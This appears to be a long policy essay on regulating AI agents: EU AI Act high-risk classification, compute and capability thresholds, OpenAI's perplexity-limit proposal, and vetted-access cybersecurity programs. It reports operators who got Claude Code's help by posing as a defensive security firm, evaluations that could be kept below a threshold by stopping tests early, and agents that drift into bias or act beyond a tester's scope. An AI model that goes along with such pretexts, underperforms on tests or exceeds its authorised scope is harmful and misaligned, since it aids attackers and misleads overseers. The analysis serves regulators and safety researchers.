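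An agent that summarizes job interviews is harder to classify. According to the draft, a tool that only presents facts about a candidate, without evaluating the candidate, may fall outside the listed use. A tool that only produces a transcript would probably fall outside it. But a one-paragraph summary of an hour's conversation has to leave out nearly everything the candidate said, and the Commission won't treat a system as procedural if it labels material "useful" or "less useful". An agent that leaves out a candidate's best answer has affected the decision, even if it gives no scores. If the hiring panel is meant to read the summaries instead of its own notes, the safer reading is that the agent is high-risk.

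So a provider that uses the word "summarize" on a product page also has to specify which meetings the agent is for and what people will do with the summaries.

### An agent sold for everything

Many providers would rather not be that specific, because an agent that can help with any office task has more potential buyers. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission treats the intended purpose as including those uses. It thus rejects the argument that a provider who names no particular use intends no high-risk use. The Commission would apply this rule especially where high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

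A disclaimer alone does not keep an agent out of the high-risk class. Suppose the office agent's terms of service prohibit employment decisions, but its home page promises help with "all your work" and a demonstration video shows it sorting résumés. The agent would still be high-risk, because the Commission looks at the overall presentation. The provider would have to describe the limits clearly and concretely in all its materials, from marketing to technical documentation.

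The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and warns that it "may set a high bar". The firm points out that many providers of general-purpose AI explicitly mention work in recruitment, legal research or government decisions. Their own advertising creates more difficulty for these providers than the presumption does.

The deeming rule can be reconciled with the Act's separate distinction between intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse" if the provider's materials determine which label applies. Misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, even if the provider could foresee it. Ranking job applicants with an agent is therefore misuse if the provider has consistently excluded hiring, but an intended use if the provider sold the agent for all office work.

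Splitting an agent into parts doesn't avoid the classification either. Suppose one agent extracts years of experience from résumés, a second enters them in a spreadsheet, and a third invites the people in the top five rows to interviews. Each task looks procedural, but together they select candidates. The European Commission would treat the three agents as a single system because their joint output influences decisions about individuals. It says explicitly that this approach covers agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

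The Commission's draft is unclear about how far this goes. One paragraph allows an exception for procedural functions that are "genuinely separable" from the high-risk system and don't feed into the decision. Another appears to deny the exceptions to any system that is part of an interconnected arrangement, such as an agentic system, and refers the reader to a paragraph on a different subject. Read literally, the second passage could make a calendar tool high-risk because a hiring agent uses it. The final version will have to resolve this, since agents routinely use such tools.

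### Does the deeming rule create a capability trigger?

The deeming rule mentions a system's "functionalities and capabilities", so the Commission may have turned an intended-use trigger into a capability trigger. One way to test this is to change one fact at a time.

The Act can classify agents with the same capability differently depending on how they are marketed. Suppose two companies sell identical agents, both able to rank applicants. If one company advertises its agent for any office task and the other consistently limits its agent to meetings, only the first agent is high-risk. A pure capability trigger would cover both, just as the 2023 chip rule covered the most powerful chips however they were marketed.

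If a provider markets an agent broadly but the agent can't read documents, ranking résumés is neither feasible nor foreseeable, and the case for deeming it a hiring tool is much weaker. If an update lets the agent read documents, the case becomes strong, even if the advertising stays the same. Capability can therefore affect how an agent is classified, but only if the provider hasn't excluded the use.

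A footnote in the draft supports this reading. Using AI to select a self-employed person for a contract can be high-risk. The European Commission explains that a tool for comparing bids is not high-risk just because it is "theoretically capable" of evaluating such a person's offer, provided that it doesn't in practice select or evaluate the person instead of the proposal. The same reasoning would apply to an agent sold strictly for programming, even if, like Claude Code, it can also do general work.

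The Act's legal trigger still depends on intended use. But a company that sells its agent as able to do anything can't narrow its marketing without giving up part of what it sells, so the agent's abilities will largely determine its status under the Act. The result is close to a capability trigger with an opt-out, like the 2023 chip rule's exemption for weaker chips not meant for data centers.

A provider might object that the Commission has gone beyond the Act. Article 3(12) refers to uses that the provider has specified, and a provider that doesn't mention hiring hasn't specified it as a use. The Digital Omnibus gives this objection some support. Its ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent covers providers in two separate cases. The first is when making such images is the system's intended purpose. The second is when the system's design or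 capabilities make such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. When the European Parliament and Council wanted capability to count on its own, they wrote that into the text, and Annex III contains no such wording for hiring.

The Commission's best answer is that a company advertising an agent "for any task" is advertising it for ranking job applicants, among other things, and a provider shouldn't be able to advertise every use without taking responsibility for any of them. This argument is convincing when the company demonstrates its agent doing hiring work. It is less convincing when the company says only "general assistant", and a court might treat the two cases differently.

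The rule's larger drawback is that it can cover harmless agents. A florist who uses a general agent only to answer email would be using a high-risk system, and the agent's provider would have had to prepare for uses in hiring and perhaps in border control. Many providers will probably exclude every listed use, and do so consistently. That is a sensible response to the guidelines, but any customer who wants a hiring agent may then have to take on the provider's duties.

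### When a deployer becomes the provider

Article 25 can move those duties to any company in the supply chain, including a deployer. According to the European Commission's draft, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name or trademark on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

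Suppose a retailer buys the office agent, which its seller has limited to meetings, and the personnel department connects it to the application inbox to rank job applicants. The retailer has changed the agent's intended purpose, so it now counts as the provider and must complete a conformity assessment. If the seller had advertised the agent for all office work, the deeming rule would already have made it high-risk, and the seller would have remained the provider. Which company is responsible for the same use can therefore depend on how the seller advertised the agent.

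The retailer may know little about how the agent works. Under Article 25(2), as amended by the European Parliament and Council in 2026, the original provider must give the new one technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system can fail, and, where relevant, provide access for testing. The Digital Omnibus also introduced fines for breaching these duties. This partly addresses the divided knowledge that Reed and colleagues described.

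But the duty to help does not apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. The careful provider, which excluded hiring in all its materials, has presumably done that. So the retailer gets the least help when it has taken on the most responsibility. This is defensible, because a company that told customers not to use its agent for hiring shouldn't have to help them do it. But the applicants then depend on an assessment by a retailer that may have only the user manual to work from.

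Article 25(4) partly fills the gap by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models, tools and other components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. This requirement doesn't apply to tools published under free and open-source licenses, but does apply to general-purpose AI models published that way.

It is also unclear how much use it takes to change an agent's purpose. If one recruiter pastes ten résumés into the agent once, the retailer hasn't rewritten its instructions or reconfigured it. But if the whole department does so every week on a manager's orders, it is hard to argue that the agent's purpose is still meetings. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, and they will need to address cases between these two, because a user can put an agent that follows ordinary language to a new use with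 one sentence.

### When drift in behavior counts as a modification

An agent's behavior can also change without anyone deciding to change it. Whether this drift has legal consequences depends mainly on whether it counts as a substantial modification, which requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change to a system after it goes on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which it was assessed.

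Suppose a hiring agent keeps notes on which candidates managers choose, and after six months the notes lead it to favor graduates of one university. The notes are arguably part of the system, so the system has changed. If the provider had not planned for this and the agent no longer meets the requirements on accuracy or bias, the change is probably a substantial modification.

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. A provider could plan for the agent to adjust the weight it gives to experience within stated limits, but could hardly plan, in any useful sense, for whatever the agent might learn.

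An agent's behavior can also drift because its surroundings change. Managers may start phrasing their requests differently, or applicants may learn which words raise their ranking. The rankings could then change even if the model, the software and the stored data were the same as on the day of the assessment. It is difficult to call this a change *to the system*, so the provider might not need a new conformity assessment, but it would still have to monitor the agent and keep it within the requirements.

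These rules on substantial modification protect people only if the system was already high-risk. Suppose the meeting assistant, which was never high-risk, begins without instructions to add remarks about which employees seem unproductive. No one has changed its intended purpose. A manager who starts using the remarks in appraisals probably does change it, and Article 25 then applies. Until then, the new behavior alone does not make the agent high-risk, because reclassification depends on a company's decision, even if the agent's behavior prompted that decision.

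### The postponed dates

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026, moved the start date for Annex III uses from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. It moved the date for products under Annex I from August 2, 2027, to August 2, 2028.

The main reason was a lack of technical standards, which tell companies in detail how to meet the Act's requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

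A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the start date can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. For a machine with a fixed design, the exemption could last for years. A provider of agents would probably lose it by replacing the underlying model with a much more capable one, so some providers of hiring agents have a reason to keep an old model.

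### Arguments over classifying agents in advance

The European Commission's preliminary view is that existing rules cover agents, and it has sought outside help with evaluating their safety and security. On that view, an agent for hiring is high-risk for the same reason as any other hiring software. An agent's autonomy and use of tools can matter elsewhere in the Act, when the Commission decides whether the underlying model poses systemic risk. The Digital Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of technology codes that helps authorities record which systems an assessment body is qualified to check, and the code doesn't make any agent high-risk.

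This position has merit because a rejected applicant suffers the same harm whether an agent or a simple scoring program did the ranking, and because a definition of "agent" would give companies another way to avoid the rules, by building systems that fall just outside it. But the position addresses only whether the law applies to agents, and the critics are mostly concerned with whether classification by purpose identifies the dangerous ones.

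Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue that classifying agents in advance misses risks created by new permissions. Suppose a customer gives the meeting assistant access to the payroll account so that it can answer questions about budgets. Its intended purpose is still meetings, so neither Annex III nor Article 25 applies, but a mistake or a malicious email could now cost the company a month's wages. Article 25 works well when a new permission comes with a new purpose listed in Annex III, such as access to the application inbox to rank applicants, but it doesn't apply when the permission only increases the damage the agent can do in its existing job.

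*AI Agents Under EU Law* starts instead with an inventory of the agent's external actions, such as sending messages or changing records. The inventory would include the payroll connection, and an inspector could compare the list with the agent's actual permissions, which is easier than judging the tone of a sales brochure. An inventory can't replace the question of purpose, though, because an email that confirms an appointment and one that rejects an applicant are the same kind of action. The company that sells a general agent also can't list every tool its customers will connect, so someone has to update the inventory for each deployed agent.

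The legal scholar Philipp Hacker and the management scholar Matthias Holweg focus on the layer that coordinates agents. In the example of the three résumé agents, this would be the program that passes the data along and picks the top five rows. The agents' providers may not know that their products are selecting candidates, but whoever set up the coordination can see the whole process. The Commission's plan to treat linked systems as one is similar, but it is clearer about what counts as the system than about which company is responsible.

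Examining the coordinating layer works best when one company has built it. Agents from separate companies can also deal with each other directly, as when an applicant's agent negotiates an interview with an employer's agent. The Commission's rule covers linked actions that together serve an intended high-risk purpose, but possibly no single party intended the combined result of such an exchange.

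## Compute and capability thresholds for AI models

The EU AI Act's rules on intended purpose don't suit general-purpose AI models, which perform many tasks, so the Act classifies those models mainly by what they can do. California and New York have similar rules for the most advanced models, and the leading developers have written their own.

### The AI Act's systemic-risk class

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that definition is hard to apply, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) to train it.

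A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception. Otherwise it has to test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's size, training data, number of users, test results, autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission says autonomy and tool use can be decisive. These criteria suit agents better than a count of training operations does, because connecting a model to a new tool requires no training. But designation puts duties on the model's provider, and a company that connects a designated model to its payroll account has no new duties as a result.

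A capability trigger has two advantages over the Act's rules on intended purpose. First, it can apply before any harm occurs, and even before anyone has a use for the model in mind, so a developer can plan tests and security in advance. Second, nobody has to work out what the provider or the user intends. The seller of an office agent can stay out of the high-risk class by excluding hiring from all its materials, but a model developer can't get below 10^25 operations by changing how it describes the model.

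### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

Every developer of a frontier model must publish basic information about the model when releasing it. A developer whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also publish a safety framework and summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law as relying on companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to check their claims.

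New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same two figures and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The revenue test in California's SB 53 only adds duties for developers that have already met the compute test. A company with $5 billion in revenue has no duties under the law if its largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train. Unlike the Commission, California cannot designate a model below the threshold. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

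### How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a December 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues, estimates that these efficiency gains amount to about sixfold a year. If a given level of capability takes *C* operations today, it should take *C* ÷ 6^*t* after *t* years. Starting from 10^26, that gives:

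- after one year, 10^26 ÷ 6, or about 1.7 × 10^25;
- after two years, 10^26 ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24.

At that rate, a model that just meets SB 53's compute threshold today would have an equally capable successor below the EU's threshold in about 15 months. The sixfold figure is an estimated average, and not every developer knows the newest methods, so the 15-month figure is only a rough guide.

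Whether this is a problem depends on the threshold's purpose. If lawmakers want to cover only the most advanced models, the threshold should stop covering older levels of capability as newer models surpass them. But if they are worried about a specific ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, that ability is just as dangerous in a cheaper model two years later.

By late 2026, even some of the most advanced models were below California's threshold of 10^26 operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that the company had used less than that to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum post by backslashN (2026). A commenter there pointed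 out that Kaplan said only "most", so Anthropic's very strongest models could have used more.

The disclosure has different consequences under the two laws. A Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations isn't a frontier model under SB 53, so the law doesn't require Anthropic to publish anything when releasing it. If Anthropic has also trained a model above 10^26, it still has to publish a safety framework, but the framework only has to cover its frontier models. The EU would presume that the smaller model has systemic risk. Kaplan also wrote that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26, and some of those could be below the EU's threshold too, though the Commission could still designate them as having systemic risk.

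A similar argument is under way over federal law. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress that would set the threshold at 10^25 operations. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports. He puts leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's disclosure suggests that this figure is too high for Anthropic, and a threshold of 10^27 would miss most of the company's recent models.

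Sacks's concern about smaller companies is more reasonable. As computing gets cheaper, more of them will be able to afford to train models with 10^25 operations. Critics of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had the same concern about its threshold of 10^26 operations, and the bill's sponsors responded by limiting it to models that also cost at least $100 million to train. A fixed threshold can therefore become both too broad and too narrow.

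### What counts as training?

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that compute was already becoming a poor stand-in for capability in 2024. Shortly after the SB 1047 veto, they write, OpenAI released o1, a model that used reinforcement learning to reason before answering, along with a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model almost certainly would not have met the bill's threshold, but it outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. Both models did better when they had more time to reason before answering, and a training threshold doesn't count the compute used for that.

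Which operations count toward training compute is also open to argument. Developers sometimes use one model to write training data for another, and they often have to restart a failed run from an earlier point. A recital in the AI Act includes the generation of synthetic data, but SB 53 doesn't mention it. A developer could therefore correctly calculate different totals for the same model under the two laws.

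Two of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples are harder to resolve. If a model keeps learning after release, its total training compute could keep growing for as long as people use it. And if a covered model discovers a more efficient design, its developer could use that design to build a stronger successor that stays below the threshold. Lawmakers could write rules for both cases, but the rules would need great technical detail and frequent revision.

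Compute can still work as a first filter. It is easy to estimate and available early, and a model far below the thresholds is less likely to be among the most advanced. But compute works much less well as the only test.

### Capability levels in developers' safety frameworks

The alternative is to test for dangerous abilities directly, as leading developers do under their own safety frameworks. They specify in advance which abilities would pose an unacceptable risk without sufficient safeguards, according to a technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. One example is helping people with basic technical backgrounds create and use biological or chemical weapons. To test for this, evaluators can have novices carry out a harmless simulation of the main steps, some with the model's help and some without, and compare their success rates.

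The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for each kind of risk. In biology, a model is at the "High" level if it meaningfully helps novices trying to create known threats. It is at the "Critical" level if it could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the whole process without human intervention once connected to tools and equipment. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing a High model, and a Critical model needs them during development too. Google DeepMind's framework has similar thresholds, called critical capability levels.

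These levels are much closer than compute to what regulators are worried about. But deciding what counts as "meaningful help" takes as much judgment as deciding what was "reasonably anticipated" did in biosecurity policy. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the product as High in biology as a precaution, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic had made a similar decision about Claude Opus 4 two months earlier. Both developers chose the cautious reading, but a company under more commercial pressure could have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same evidence.

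SB 53 combines compute and capability thresholds. A developer's compute and revenue determine whether it must publish a framework, and the framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Using a rough measure such as compute to decide who must publish is sensible. But the developer still writes the definitions, runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean, much as scientists made the first assessment of their own experiments under the US biosecurity policies.

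### How much testing is enough?

An agent's test results depend on how much work the evaluators let it do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, showed this in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (March 2026). It tested seven models on a 32-step attack against a simulated corporate network and varied how many tokens, or small pieces of text, each could process.

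Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Each tenfold increase added roughly the same amount, and the researchers saw no sign of this leveling off. Using the larger budget required no special skill from the person running the agent. Newer models also did better on the same budget. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, averaged 9.8. The best single run reached step 22. In April the institute reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts.

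A result like this is a lower bound on what the agent can do with a given token budget. An agent that fails at 10 million tokens might succeed at 100 million, and an attacker with enough money can pay for the larger budget. So a rule that applies to agents "able to break into a corporate network" has to specify the budget. Otherwise a developer could stay below the threshold by ending the test early, without misreporting any results.

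Tools raise the same problem, except that people often add them after the test. Suppose evaluators give a model a command line and find that it can't map an unfamiliar network. After release, a customer connects it to a network scanner that can. The model hasn't changed, but the deployed agent can now complete the step where the tested version failed. A pre-release test that correctly placed the agent below the threshold is therefore out of date.

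Elicitation is the effort to get the best performance out of a model. In Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, the term covers improvements to an agent's scaffold, tools and prompts. The study makes separate forecasts for agents with low and high elicitation, and describes the low ones as conservative because nobody has optimized those agents. This approach is useful for regulation. Evaluators could report a range and apply the rule to the upper end, or set the threshold low enough to leave a margin for later improvements.

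Neither method can anticipate every tool, so someone has to repeat the test when an agent gains an important new one. The model's developer has the expertise to do this but may not know about the tool, and the customer who added it probably can't run a serious cyber evaluation. As a practical compromise, the developer could test the model with common types of tools, and customers could report when they connect any other type.

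### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that needs no tasks or tools. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A model reads a passage one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. For a passage of *N* tokens, the calculation is:

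log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × the sum of ln(probability the model gave to each actual next token)

Perplexity is *e* raised to that number. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" and to promise not to cross them until they understand their models better and have better tools for monitoring them. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that he doesn't say where the first limit should be. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a week later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits, with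 safeguards required before each step up.

OpenAI also published scores for its own models, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest. Stanciuc calls these perplexity scores, but they must be log-perplexity, since perplexity can't go below 1. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the improvement is like going from about 2.7 equally likely options to 2.2. Over the period of this seemingly small improvement, OpenAI's models went from fluent conversation to solving open problems in mathematics.

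Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity limit would account for better training methods. If a developer got the same predictions from a sixth of the compute, the model would still reach the limit. This matters because models have recently been improving quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI would reach a limit 0.05 below its current score in about four months at the new rate, compared with more than two years at the old one.

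Kaplan welcomed the proposal but raised three objections. His main one was that perplexity measures only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), he pointed out that GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, another name for log-perplexity, but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the later o3 scores 149 with roughly the same loss as GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores only 137, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

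The second objection is that developers could easily cheat by adjusting how they train a model so that its perplexity looks worse without making the model weaker. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models unintended behavior. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

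The first objection is especially serious for agents, because models learn much of what makes them useful for writing code and other long tasks through reinforcement learning. A practical problem is that OpenAI measured its models on text from its own codebase, which other companies can't use. A common limit would need a shared set of text that none of the developers had trained on, and once they had it, someone would have to make sure it stayed out of their training data.

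Still, Pachocki never proposed using perplexity alone, so he and Kaplan agree on more than their exchange might suggest. Kaplan would add measures of a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. But the limit would then depend on test results again, which would bring back all the questions about budgets and tools.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

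Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these problems by regulating large developers as companies. Regulation could depend, for example, on a company's total annual spending on AI research or computing power. Only five to ten American firms develop frontier models, and each spends hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so regulators could identify them without agreeing on what counts as a training run. A company also couldn't escape regulation by splitting its work among several smaller models.

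Kaplan's disclosure strengthens this case. He calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though many of Anthropic's models took relatively little of it to train. A company may use enormous amounts of compute on experiments that lead to an efficient model. A threshold based on that model's training run would miss most of that compute, while one based on the company's annual spending would include it.

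A rule about companies can also cover risks that aren't tied to any one model, such as theft of research secrets or an employee sabotaging a safety system. It can apply before anyone agrees on which model properties are dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main purpose of regulation, for now, is to help the government and the public learn about the risks, and the largest developers will usually encounter new ones first.

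The objection from Gardhouse and colleagues that small firms can build or run capable agents has become stronger as training has become more efficient. If costs fall in line with Ho's estimate, a model that costs $100 million in computing to train today would cost about $17 million next year and under $3 million the year after. A small firm may not even need to train a model, because it can download a published one and spend its money on the scaffold and tools.

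Ball and Ramakrishnan leave room for other approaches, including rules on harmful uses. Their proposal is a good way to decide who should study new dangers and protect the most valuable models, but it is much less useful for deciding which deployed agents need oversight. If a ten-person firm gives a downloaded model access to its clients' bank accounts, a regulator looking only at the largest developers would have no reason to know about it.

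## Access for vetted users and declared purposes

Developers usually respond to a model's dangerous abilities by adding safeguards that refuse or block certain requests. In cybersecurity, these safeguards also hinder the professionals who protect computer systems. Many of them were running into high refusal rates by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now relax some safeguards for users they have vetted. Their programs use an intended-use trigger based on the user's purpose, whereas the EU AI Act's trigger is based on the provider's.

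Two customers can therefore get very different help from essentially the same model. Liu, in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, describes the two models as identical except that Mythos has looser safeguards for vetted users. OpenAI also trains special versions of its models for cybersecurity. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often the company's models carried out advanced security requests, such as getting around a login check. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of the same model reserved for vetted users, completed 95%.

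### Why a request doesn't reveal its purpose

Companies often hire people to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, a practice called penetration testing. Suppose two people ask a model to test whether an outsider could read patient records through a hospital's booking software. One works for the hospital, and the other wants to sell the records. Their requests can be identical, and so can the most useful answer. The hospital has agreed to only one of the tests, but nothing in the software shows that agreement to the model.

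A longer record of requests is of limited help in judging how dangerous a user is. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. Dozens of medium-risk operations in their data each used about as many techniques as the most dangerous one. The researchers expect it to become harder to judge how dangerous people are from what they ask a model to do.

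In biology, too, people who want to do harm can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. In September 2026 the company disclosed that it had banned accounts linked to biological research it considered risky. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company was uncertain about the scientists' aims but had found that they got around its regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. "We do not assert that they intended harm," the company wrote in a passage quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. Because Anthropic could observe the evasion, it didn't have to determine the scientists' intent to justify the bans.

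### Who can apply, and for what

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* dates the start of OpenAI's program, now called Daybreak, to February 2026. Anthropic introduced its current three tiers in October, and Google launched its Fairwind Program in September.

| Program and tier | Who may apply | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organizations and adults applying for themselves | Fewer refusals on some general models |
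| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and access to special cybersecurity models |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Defensive work such as analyzing malware and confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Authorized penetration tests and development of attack tools |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations, for up to 25 users | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids |
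| Google, Fairwind | Organizations | A Gemini model for cybersecurity and an agent that repairs code |

All three companies start by checking who the applicant is. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals who apply to OpenAI need a government ID. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains that individuals may also have to take a live selfie, and that organizations must give their legal name, address and registration number. Google reviews an organization's security history and its "record of ethical operations", according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*.

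Applicants to OpenAI and Anthropic also describe the work they want to do. For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks for evidence of this. A company's own testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. An outside testing firm can offer a professional accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a software flaw. A small firm with neither needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and a recent document from client work. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

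This evidence can show that an applicant does security work for a living. That makes an honest purpose more likely, but it doesn't establish what an employee will later want from the model.

The companies also consider things besides intent. OpenAI weighs how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Anthropic is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass the capabilities on or put them to another use. Some requests are prohibited whatever the user's purpose. For example, every Anthropic tier bans extortion and mass destruction of data.

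OpenAI's biology program follows the same pattern. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* limits access to organizations whose research purpose fits their institutional mission. These organizations must put someone in charge of watching for insider threats and must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, the same deadline US biosecurity policy now sets for reporting dangerous research.

### What happens after approval

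Like a cloud provider, an AI developer can keep monitoring its customers after approving them, because it runs the model on every request. Anthropic requires most vetted users to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and its program normally includes human review of automated warnings. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI also monitors vetted users. Google DeepMind leaves part of the monitoring to its customers, which must track how their employees use the model.

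None of the three lets approved organizations freely share their access. A security firm that wants to use Claude for clients needs separate approval from Anthropic, and the clients usually receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. If clients could send their own requests, people Anthropic hadn't vetted would be using the model.

This monitoring mainly targets misuse, but an agent can also cause harm that its user never intended. An honest tester might ask an agent to examine one server and find that it has moved on to another company's. Checking the tester's identity does not prevent this. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from "misuse or misalignment", and it advises customers to run them in isolated environments and review their actions.

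### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity involving Claude Code, its programming agent. The activity turned out to be an espionage campaign against about thirty organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The operators had posed as a legitimate security firm doing defensive tests. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that they succeeded against a small number of targets and attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

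Anthropic spent the next ten days investigating the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. It made the case public on November 13. The announcement doesn't give a start date for the campaign, so we can't tell how long the false story had worked before Anthropic noticed anything.

The case is strong evidence against taking users at their word, but weaker evidence against vetting, because the operators gave their story to the model and nobody had asked them for proof. Under Anthropic's current rules, a testing firm would need accreditation or something comparable to get the Red Team tier. A state intelligence service could probably set up a company that met those requirements, but this would take time and leave records for investigators.

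### The case for vetting

Without vetting, a developer must offer a dangerous function to everyone or to no one. Offering it to no one would keep defenders from using it for security work. OpenAI, for example, used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and reported them to Google so that it could fix them before criminals found them. OpenAI's own researchers did this work, but vetted security teams can use the same model on other software.

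Vetting also gives an injured party someone to hold responsible. Under OpenAI's terms for organizations, false information in an application is a material breach of contract. The customer is responsible for everything done with its credentials. If it breaks the rules, it must also cover other people's claims, unless it is a government body that can't legally agree to do so. This liability should worry a security firm with assets and a reputation, but it won't worry a foreign intelligence service.

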